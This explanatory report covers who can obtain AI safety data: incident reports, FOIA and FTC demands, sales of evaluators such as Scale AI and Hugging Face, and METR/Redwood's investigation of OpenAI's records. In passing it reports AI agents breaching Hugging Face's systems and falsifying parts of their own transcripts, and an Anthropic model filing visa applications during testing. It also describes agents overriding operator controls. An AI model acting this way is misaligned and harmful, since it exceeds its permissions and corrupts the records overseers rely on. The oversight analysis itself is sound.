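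| The FTC | Yes, if state officials choose to share it | Yes, with a civil investigative demand |
| The European AI Office | Possibly from New York; California and Illinois list no foreign recipient | Yes, if it needs the report to check compliance with the AI Act |

In California, an official body can ask a judge to keep information secret if it received the information in confidence and the need for secrecy outweighs the need for the evidence. The protection belongs to the official body, so Larch cannot use it to withhold its own copy. Larch might argue that the report contains trade secrets, but a judge would usually respond by restricting who can see it.

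Getting the report is only the beginning for a claimant. It says little, but its date tells the claimant which logs to ask for.

### Reports held by federal agencies

The federal Freedom of Information Act applies to reports that a developer or a state sends to a federal agency. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the federal government. State governments count as outside sources, so the exemption can apply to a report that California forwards to a federal agency.

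The leading case on what counts as "confidential" is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court did not decide whether the government's promise is required.

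Larch's private instructions to its model would easily meet this test. An account of the model misbehaving might not, because the information must also be commercial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a request for the names of companies that supplied drugs for executions. It held that information does not become commercial merely because its release could hurt a company's business. A journalist could make the same argument if Larch objected to releasing an incident report mainly because of the damage to its reputation.

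An agency that relies on Exemption 4 must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and since 2016 it must also show that it foresees harm from disclosure. A 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to notify the company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop the release. Neither Exemption 4 nor the order allows an agency to withhold a document from Congress.

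The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the federal body that tests advanced models. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The announcement did not include the confidentiality terms. Such an agreement can't override the Freedom of Information Act, but a promise of secrecy would help a company satisfy the *Argus Leader* test. The center's own scores and conclusions are harder to protect this way, since it did not obtain them from the company. The exemptions for internal government advice or classified information might cover them instead.

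The center has become more secretive and may also be losing some of its independence. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. In August, members of Congress had asked why the center suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House staff who only advise the president, so a journalist would have to ask the center for its own copy of anything it sent them.

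**The Super Intelligence Force**, a task force President Trump created on October 4 and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also wants incident reports. Days later, responding to news that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, the Force called reporting such incidents and fixing their consequences a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The article does not specify any penalties or means of enforcement. In September, CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, had found that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. A task force can't create such a duty by announcing it, so developers that report to the Force appear to be doing so voluntarily unless another law applies.

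The Force does not appear to have published any confidentiality rules for the reports it wants. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to make recommendations and that Clayton has said it is considering mandatory reporting. The deadline is in early February 2027 if the period began when Trump created the Force.

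A journalist might not be able to use the Freedom of Information Act to get records from the Force. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act did not cover a presidential task force of senior officials, because the task force had no substantial authority independent of the president. A court could reach the same conclusion about the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Journalists could still use the Act to request incident reports that the Force's members keep and use at their own agencies.

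Investigators are much better placed than journalists to see these reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the Force's leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main contact with the Force, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. A developer that sends the Force a candid report should therefore assume that federal enforcement officials may read it.

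Federal reports may also cover many more events than state reports do. On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They also define near-misses, which come close to being incidents, and neither definition requires that anyone be hurt.

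The state and federal systems may eventually merge. All three states let developers meet the state reporting duty by following a federal rule or guidance document, provided it is at least roughly as strict and the state has approved it. In California, the developer could then report only to the federal government, and the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply instead of SB 53's exemption. New York would still require a copy of the report. Illinois would approve only a federal system that also required independent audits.

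### The demands of October 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face breach. At the start of October, he announced an investigative subpoena seeking more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A report under SB 53 would have given him little information, even if the law had required OpenAI to file one.

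The subpoena avoids the limits of SB 53 without exposing the documents to the public. California law generally forbids officials to reveal private business information obtained with such a subpoena, except for uses such as court proceedings. The state's public-records law also exempts the attorney general's investigation files, and the California Supreme Court held in 1993 that this type of exemption can still apply after the investigation ends. A lawsuit is a greater risk to OpenAI than public disclosure. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable".

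The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC is asking for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

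If Larch received a similar demand, it could not refuse by arguing that SB 53 exempts its report from public-records requests. It could withhold its lawyers' memorandum as privileged and ask the FTC to narrow the demand. But the FTC normally puts such petitions on its public record, so objecting may draw attention to the documents a company wants to protect.

Once the FTC has the documents, the company gets stronger protection than Exemption 4 offers. Section 21 of the FTC Act generally forbids the agency to share them with outsiders without the company's consent. It also exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, so the agency doesn't have to prove that they are commercial or confidential. A company gets the same exemption if it hands over documents voluntarily in place of a demand, but not if it simply sends an incident report to the Super Intelligence Force.

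Section 21 has several exceptions. The FTC may share the documents with other federal and state law enforcement agencies if those agencies certify that they will keep the documents confidential and use them only for law enforcement. It could, for example, give Bonta documents that OpenAI had not sent him. The FTC may also give the documents to a congressional committee, but it must notify the company if the committee asks for information marked confidential. If the FTC sues, it can use the documents as evidence, and the company has to ask the judge to keep the sensitive parts out of public view.

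### What the FTC can share abroad

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share these documents with foreign law enforcement agencies. Congress passed it to help the FTC pursue cross-border fraud and spam, and in 2020 extended it until September 30, 2027. The foreign agency must promise confidentiality and show that its law allows it to keep that promise. It must generally need the documents for a case about fraud, deception or other practices substantially similar to those the FTC polices. With the US attorney general's approval, the FTC can also help with some foreign criminal cases. It can't use this power to share documents from antitrust investigations, or to share with agencies of countries the US has designated as state sponsors of terrorism.

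A European consumer authority would have a good case for seeing the OpenAI documents if it suspected the company of misleading users about safety. The AI Office could count as a foreign law enforcement agency, because the Act's definition includes multinational organisations made up of states. But if the Office were investigating a late incident report, it would struggle to show that lateness resembles consumer deception. It would have a better argument if the company had made a misleading public statement about the same incident.

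The SAFE WEB Act also allows the FTC to use its own compulsory powers on behalf of a foreign law enforcement agency. This could help Australia, which has little power to compel OpenAI to produce its logs. The Australian parliamentary inquiry probably doesn't count as a law enforcement agency, but the country's consumer regulator does. If the regulator was investigating possible deception, it could ask the FTC to demand the logs. The FTC would have to consider whether Australia would give it similar help in return, whether helping would damage the American public interest, and whether the conduct had harmed a significant number of people. The FTC could still refuse, but the Act is one of the few legal routes by which a foreign regulator could get an American developer's logs without the developer's consent.

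### Do investigations punish candour?

Developers have reason to fear that investigators will use a candid report against them. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the state's AI law. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny. Their warning applies especially to the Super Intelligence Force, because one of its leaders runs the FTC.

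The Force itself has begun to accept this argument. In mid-October it told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At a meeting on November 12, its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because the existing approach to enforcement might deter companies from sharing important information. An unnamed official described the meeting to Bloomberg, whose account the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Ferguson attended the meeting, but the FTC had sent its demands a month earlier.

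Bonta argues for enforcement because developers are responsible for the damage their models do, whether or not they are open about it. Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose what to reveal and when, as OpenAI did when it delayed telling the Australian agencies. A company suspected of misleading its customers is unlikely to volunteer the documents that would prove it. The FTC's demands cover marketing as well as incidents, so its staff can compare what a company told customers with what its engineers knew.

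The events of autumn 2026 offer some evidence about which effect is stronger. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October and received the FTC's demand soon afterwards. The FTC had confirmed its investigation of the AI companies two weeks before it sent the demands, so the timing is not good evidence that it was punishing Anthropic for its candour. OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had notified about 100 outside organisations of its models' behaviour, although California was already investigating it. So the investigations did not stop either company from disclosing incidents. They may have made the disclosures less detailed, but outsiders cannot check this. Both companies also knew that investigators might find the incidents anyway.

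On this evidence, the argument about candour justifies limited protection for what a company reports, but not an end to investigations. A general limit on liability would benefit companies that stay silent as much as those that report. A limit that depended on a prompt and complete report would give companies a reason to file one. It would still only partly reassure them, because a federal agency's promise not to bring a case doesn't bind Bonta or a private claimant.

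### Sharing reports more widely

Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should share safety data more widely among themselves. They say that most of the cost is in collecting the information, and that the money is largely wasted if a report stays in a state agency that can't act on it. They want governors, legislators and federal agencies to see reports, provided everyone keeps them confidential. States often lack the expertise to assess national security threats, which the federal government is better placed to handle.

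Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict how officials share what they learn about developers' internal use of AI. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports, but do not mention the regular summaries of internal risks. New York allows officials to share both. The summaries may be more useful than incident reports, because they can describe a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt.

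Arnold and Llerena also want the United States to exchange selected information with close allies. The European AI Office will receive reports that could help protect Americans, and it could share them under Article 78(5) of the AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute could offer technical expertise in return. When a weakness affects many companies, Arnold and Llerena want governments to warn those companies and sometimes the public.

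This is a strong case for sending a warning about a software flaw to everyone who needs to repair it, but a weaker one for sending a full evaluation log, because every recipient becomes another custodian. The condition that everyone keeps the material confidential would also be hard to meet in the United States. A federal agency can't promise to withhold a report from Congress, and it may have to defend Exemption 4 in court against a journalist. The FTC can make a firmer promise to foreign partners, because the SAFE WEB Act exempts material from public requests if a foreign law enforcement agency provided it on the condition that it stay confidential. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more of the technical skill needed to understand a European evaluation log than the FTC does, but the exemption doesn't cover the center.

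## What happens to safety data when its holder is bought?

Larch's rival Alder has no right to see the log of the June test, but it could buy Tern, the London evaluator that keeps a copy. Whether Alder could then read the log would depend on the deal's structure and on a few lines in Tern's contract with Larch. Several large developers faced this problem in June 2025, when Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, a company that labelled data and tested models for Meta's competitors. Hugging Face's customers have the same problem now, because Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the platform.

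### Five ways to acquire Tern

| Deal | What happens to Tern's copy of the log | Does Larch have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder buys Tern's shares | It stays with Tern, which Alder now controls | Only if the contract gives it one |
| Alder buys Tern's business and records, but not the company | It moves to Alder | Usually, because Tern needs consent to hand over the log |
| Alder buys a minority stake | It stays with Tern, though Alder may get a seat on the board | Rarely |
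| Alder hires Tern's engineers and licenses its tests | It stays with Tern, but the engineers remember some of it | Rarely |
| Tern becomes insolvent and Alder buys its assets | It moves to Alder if the contract or the court allows | Larch can object in court |

In a share purchase, Tern remains the same legal person, so its contract with Larch continues without any legal transfer. Even a clause that forbids Tern from assigning the contract may not help Larch. When the drug company Roche bought BioVeris in 2007, it merged a temporary subsidiary into BioVeris, which survived with a new owner. Meso Scale Diagnostics, which had a contract with BioVeris, argued that this was a forbidden assignment, but a Delaware court rejected the argument in 2013.

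The contract still binds Tern after the sale, but it may not stop Alder from seeing the log. Confidentiality agreements often let the recipient share information with its "affiliates", meaning other companies in the same group. Larch may have agreed to this so that a Tern subsidiary could help with the test. When the sale closes, Alder becomes an affiliate too. If the contract also limits the group to using the log for Larch's project, Alder still can't lawfully use it to improve its own model, though Larch would struggle to find out if it did.

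An asset purchase protects Larch better because the log passes from one company to another. English law lets Tern assign its rights under a contract, but Tern can transfer its duties only if Larch agrees. If Alder took the log knowing that Tern had no right to hand it over, Larch could sue Alder directly for breach of confidence. Data protection law also applies because the log contains two stray names. Alder would need a lawful reason to hold the names and would normally have to tell the two people that it had them.

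Some deals are hard to classify. In December 2025, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, describes it as an agreement to license technology and hire engineers, while Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* calls it a non-exclusive agreement to buy assets. Groq's chief executive was among those who moved to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. If Alder made a similar deal with Tern, the engineers who moved would still owe a duty of confidence, but nobody could check what they remember. Tern would keep the log but have few experienced staff left to guard it.

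### What a new owner might do

A rival that controls Tern could learn how Larch's unreleased model performs and where it fails. No buyer is publicly known to have done this with an evaluation log, but Facebook, now Meta, did something similar with consumer data. In 2013 it bought Onavo, an Israeli company with an app that routed people's phone traffic through its servers. Internal documents that the British Parliament published in 2018 show that Facebook used this traffic to measure how many people used competing apps. In 2023 an Australian court fined two Meta subsidiaries a total of A$20 million for not properly telling users about this.

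If the buyer is foreign, its home government may be able to order it to retrieve the log, even if the buyer never reads it.

A new owner can also change how long a company keeps data and who may see it. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it had no reliable way to automatically match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later WhatsApp changed its terms to let the companies link them. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving it misleading information, but did not undo the purchase.

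Deleting data can also cause problems. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software it already used to record the settings and results of model training runs. Neptune gave its other customers about three months to export their records, after which it planned to close its hosted service and delete whatever remained. If Neptune did as it promised, this kept the records from OpenAI, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI read them. But a customer that missed the deadline could have lost its only record of how it trained a model, which an investigator might later need.

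### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI was a particularly sensitive company for a developer to invest in. It employed many people to write and label training data for leading developers, so it often saw what they were working on. Its research lab also tested models and ranked them on private sets of questions. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the federal testing center, chose Scale as the first outside company approved to evaluate models on its behalf.

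Four months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI and took some colleagues with him, but he kept his seat on Scale's board. A typical change-of-control clause applies when someone acquires most of the voting shares, so it would not have covered this deal.

Within days, Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, intended to stop using it. It also reported that Meta's competitors feared that working with Scale could reveal their research priorities to Meta. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale too, but said it had started to do so before the deal.

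Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data. No court or regulator had imposed these commitments. Wang's seat on the board made them harder to rely on, because directors of American companies normally have a broad right to inspect company records. Scale could have asked him to give up that right for customers' files, and a customer negotiating a new contract could reasonably have insisted that Scale do so.

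None of this shows that Meta obtained a competitor's data. The one documented lapse came from poor security and would have mattered whoever owned Scale. In late June, Business Insider found that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some described confidential work for Google and xAI, and others described work for Meta.

The customers who left protected their future work, but Scale kept the data they had already sent unless their contracts required it to delete or return it. Their leaving also would not have removed any advantage Meta might have had in public rankings. If Meta's researchers saw Scale's private questions, Meta could train its models on them and get scores that overstated the models' ability. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders couldn't rule it out from the scores alone.

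### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is best known for its public models, but organisations can also create private datasets there to deal with licensing or privacy issues, according to its *Hub documentation*. SiliconANGLE reports that the company also sells private versions of its whole platform, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hosts benchmark evaluations. Its paying customers include organisations that work on closed AI systems, some of them chipmakers, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, which relays a CNBC report. A developer, or one of Nvidia's competitors, could therefore be keeping an unpublished test there.

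Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Nvidia agreed on September 3 to pay $12.93 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, who negotiated it as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* gave the same timetable after he resigned, though Hugging Face did not comment on the deal's status. About $11.9 billion of the price will go to Hugging Face's stockholders, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks Nvidia's filings. Nvidia therefore appears to be buying the company itself, so Hugging Face's contracts with its customers should continue.

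Nvidia has made four main promises about Hugging Face. The platform will stay open to the whole AI industry, people will still choose which models and datasets to upload and download, and it will support other companies' chips. According to Inside the Suits, those three promises are in a filing to the American securities regulator. The fourth is that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits treats this as Huang's personal promise, which might worry customers now that he has gone, but Nvidia also published it on its own blog.

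All four promises are about openness and choice of hardware. Nvidia's announcement contains no commitment about private repositories, customers' data or the records of the July breach. Hugging Face's terms of service require the company to protect private repositories with specified safeguards but reserve a right of access, according to *Private Repository Confidentiality*, an outside analysis by ConductAtlas. After the sale, the people who exercise that right will work for a subsidiary of Nvidia.

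Nvidia could learn a lot from usage records without opening a private file. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models were becoming popular and which datasets customers were downloading. If a developer suddenly downloaded several tests of biological knowledge, Nvidia could guess what the developer was worried about. A promise to keep repositories private might not cover these records.

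Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face creates a conflict of interest over the records of the July breach. Hugging Face's server logs show what OpenAI's agents did on its systems and could support a legal claim against OpenAI. Nvidia has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic financially, as NDTV notes, and it sells OpenAI chips. Once the deal closes, Nvidia will be able to influence whether Hugging Face sues, how hard it pursues the claim and what it volunteers to investigators. Nvidia could not lawfully have the logs destroyed while Hugging Face expects litigation or an investigation, because the duty to preserve evidence continues under a new owner. Several outside organisations took part in OpenAI's investigation and may hold overlapping records, so someone might notice if important entries disappeared.

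Fears about the purchase go beyond the current evidence. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that in November a technology blogger urged people to download models before Hugging Face shut down, and that the company's chief executive replied that it was not shutting down. The article also says that Hugging Face removed a modified model for breaking its content policy, and that there was no evidence Nvidia was involved. Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet, so the company's behavior after the deal closes will be a better guide to the purchase's effects.

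Nvidia's security also matters to Hugging Face's customers. Before Huang resigned, Nvidia's board began an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board said it had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). But a spy who compromised a senior manager at a parent company might also reach its subsidiaries' files.

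### Contract clauses and deletion

Larch's cheapest protection is a well-written change-of-control clause. It should require Tern to tell Larch about a sale before closing, let Larch end the contract, and make Tern delete or return the log before the buyer takes over. It should also name other triggers, such as a competitor buying any significant stake, taking a board seat or hiring most of the team that ran the test. Otherwise Alder could avoid the clause by structuring its deal like Meta's with Scale. The definition of "affiliates" should exclude any company that joins Tern's group through a later sale.

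A buyer will pay less for Tern if such a clause lets all its customers leave. Tern may also have promised a buyer to keep the talks secret. A small evaluator that needs Larch's business will probably accept the clause anyway, but a large cloud host probably won't.

A company has leverage over a partner that depends on it, as OpenAI has shown. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought the parent company of Cursor, a coding tool, for $60 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor from November 2026 because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. The article describes no breach by SpaceX. OpenAI's threat had force because Cursor needs access to models every day. Larch, by contrast, would have little to withhold from Tern once the test was over, and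 withdrawing future access would not recover the log.

Tern can solve that problem by deleting the log before closing, if it can delete every copy. There may be copies in Tern's backups and on the laptops of the engineers who wrote the report. A signed certificate of deletion gives Larch someone to sue if a copy turns up later. But if the test has caused harm and a lawsuit is likely, Tern must keep the log. It could give a sealed copy to an independent law firm before the sale and delete its own, so that a court could still get the evidence but Alder's staff couldn't browse it. The two sides should agree on this in advance, because a court may suspect a company that moves evidence just before a sale.

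Alder may learn confidential information even if the sale falls through, because buyers inspect a company before they pay for it. Competitors commonly use a "clean team", a small group, often of outside lawyers and consultants, that reads sensitive documents and gives the buyer only a summary. Even the clean team doesn't seem to need Larch's log, because Alder can value Tern from its revenue, its contracts and examples of its methods, without knowing how one customer's model performed.

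After the acquisition closes, Tern could keep a separate team for Larch's work, with its own storage, that doesn't report to Alder's researchers. How reliable this separation is depends on who checks it. Alder would appoint Tern's managers, set their pay and control the computer systems, so Larch should ask for access records and an outside auditor. If the attack recorded in the log still works, deletion is safer than any separation.

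### What regulators can require

Competition authorities can require a merging company to keep confidential information from some of its staff. In 2017 the FTC reviewed the chipmaker Broadcom's purchase of Brocade, which made switches for data storage networks. Broadcom also supplied chips to Cisco, Brocade's main competitor in that market, and so had Cisco's confidential information. The FTC allowed the deal on condition that Broadcom kept this information from the staff who would compete with Cisco and accepted an outside monitor to check that it did.

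That condition would suit Hugging Face, which sells tools to chipmakers that compete with its new owner, Nvidia. The Justice Department has asked about Hugging Face's competitors, whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals, according to NDTV. NDTV's report does not mention questions about customers' private data, though they would fit within an inquiry into harm to rivals. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the related concern that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. The department can block a deal only by persuading a court that it would damage competition, so customers who want their files protected should explain how access to them would help Nvidia compete unfairly.

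American law requires companies to notify the authorities before large mergers but exempts purchases of non-voting shares, such as Meta's stake in Scale. The authorities can still investigate these purchases afterwards, but by then the new investor may already have seen the data.

Governments review foreign investment to guard against spying and sabotage. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can impose conditions on a foreign purchase, and the president can block it. Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data about Americans. The best-known data case involved Grindr, a dating app for gay men. The Chinese company Kunlun had bought it without asking for approval, and in 2019 CFIUS told Kunlun to sell it. Reuters reported that year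 that engineers in Beijing had been able to see users' private messages and HIV status, but it found no evidence of misuse. CFIUS therefore seems to have acted on access alone. It did so about three years after Kunlun took control, and Kunlun did not complete the sale until 2020.

CFIUS can't review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face because both are American companies. It could review a foreign company's purchase of Larch, and its member agencies would probably care a great deal about logs that contain attack methods.

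Britain's rules fit Tern's situation better because they also apply to domestic buyers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company that does certain sensitive work, including some kinds of AI. Ministers can also examine a purchase of valuable information without the company that holds it. In 2022 they allowed the British investment firm Epiris to buy Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, on condition that Sepura tightened its controls on sensitive information. They could ask Tern to do the same. But the Act protects national security, so it would cover the working attack in Larch's log but probably not Larch's private instructions to its model.

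### What a bankruptcy court can impose

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data from about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for the business in May, but TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the next month with a bid of $305 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent. By then about 1.9 million customers had asked the company to delete their data.

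American bankruptcy law restricts sales of consumers' personal data that would break the seller's own privacy policy. The court needs a report from an independent privacy ombudsman before it can approve such a sale. 23andMe had told customers in its policy that it might sell their data in a bankruptcy, but the court had an ombudsman appointed. He recommended asking customers for separate consent. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on June 27 without requiring that consent.

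The structure of the deal helped. 23andMe moved its business into a new subsidiary and sold TTAM the subsidiary's shares, which made it harder for the states to argue that one company was disclosing the data to another. TTAM also accepted conditions that the court's approval made enforceable:

- It would keep 23andMe's privacy policies and let customers delete their data or withdraw from research.
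- It would email customers before the sale closed.
- It would set up a privacy advisory board and pay for two years of identity theft monitoring.
- It would pass genetic data to a later buyer only if that buyer was American and adopted the same policies.

The last condition is the most useful for safety data because it also binds the data's next owner, which most confidentiality contracts don't. But TTAM had offered these terms to win approval, and its leader had run 23andMe for years. The states were also strong opponents with millions of residents to protect.

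Larch would have a weaker position if an American evaluator went bankrupt while holding Larch's log. The ombudsman rule covers people who bought something for personal or household use, so it doesn't cover a developer's trade secrets. The court can usually let a bankrupt company transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids this, and it will usually ignore a clause that ends the contract because of the bankruptcy. A buyer that takes over the contract must also accept its duty of confidence. If nobody takes it over, Larch may be left with a claim for damages against a company that can't pay.

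Larch can improve its chances by stating in the contract that it owns the log and that the evaluator only holds it. A bankrupt company can't normally sell property that belongs to someone else. Larch would still need to hear about the sale in time to ask the judge for the log's return, and a judge may approve a sale within weeks.

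## What happens when outside evaluators and suppliers hold the data?

The surest way to keep the log of the June test from a buyer of Tern is for Tern never to have a copy. Outsiders can study a developer's records without taking them away, as three researchers did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An evaluator without a copy has much less that a court, a thief or a new owner could obtain, but it also has less evidence if the developer disputes its findings.

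### Copies, visits and results

In June, Tern ran the test on its own machines and kept the log. It could instead have sent staff to work on Larch's computers, or sent Larch the test and received only the score.

| Arrangement | Who can receive a demand? | Who can check the findings? | What remains afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern receives a copy | Larch and Tern, for the whole log; in criminal cases, their hosts too | Tern, for as long as it keeps the copy | A full log at Tern, plus any backups |
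| Tern works inside Larch's systems | Larch for the log; Tern for its notes, drafts and emails | Tern during the visit, but only Larch afterwards | Tern's notes and its staff's memories; Larch's record of what they opened |
| Tern sends the test and receives results | Larch for the log; Tern for the test and the score | Larch, unless Tern can repeat the test | The score at Tern; the test at Larch |

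If Tern's staff work inside Larch's systems, a claimant's lawyer can still question them about what they read. While they have working passwords, the lawyer could also argue that Tern controls the log because it has the practical ability to obtain it. A court that requires a legal right to obtain the log would probably disagree, since Larch let Tern read the log but not take it. Larch can end the argument by closing the accounts as soon as the work is done.

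Having Tern receive only results is the safest arrangement for Larch and the worst for Tern. Larch sees the test and could train its next model on the answers. Tern can't tell whether Larch ran the test on the right model, or ran it five times and reported the best score. Tern could hold back some questions and try them after the model went on sale, but developers often add safeguards before release, so a different score wouldn't prove that Larch had cheated.

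### OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Greenblatt, who worked as a contractor for METR, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that misbehave. They wrote a joint report after six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

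OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The researchers could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke at length with nine of its researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR has argued that a thorough investigation should include running every model involved and scanning the training data for similar incidents,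 according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

The researchers found that OpenAI's first selection of records was badly incomplete, which they could not have discovered if they had received only results. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. For the 15 messages about Hugging Face, they found only three of the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the researchers had about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. The researchers estimated that this larger set covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main communication channel.

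Anyone who wants to check the report now has to go back to OpenAI. There are good reasons to check it. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

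OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what the researchers published, except the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained the main model. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

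That statement is a useful safeguard, but readers have to trust the people who wrote it. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

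It is less clear what the researchers kept. On August 1, OpenAI sent an unfinished draft and some supplementary material to the researchers' own accounts, and they edited the report away from OpenAI's offices. The transcripts seem to have stayed with OpenAI. In one footnote, the researchers say they are not sure they reconstructed a message correctly, because they were away from the offices when they added it. Their description of the terms covers scope, access and redaction, but not deletion.

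### The FTC's interest in METR

An unnamed source said on September 30 that the FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from METR, as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that the demands would probably come within weeks.

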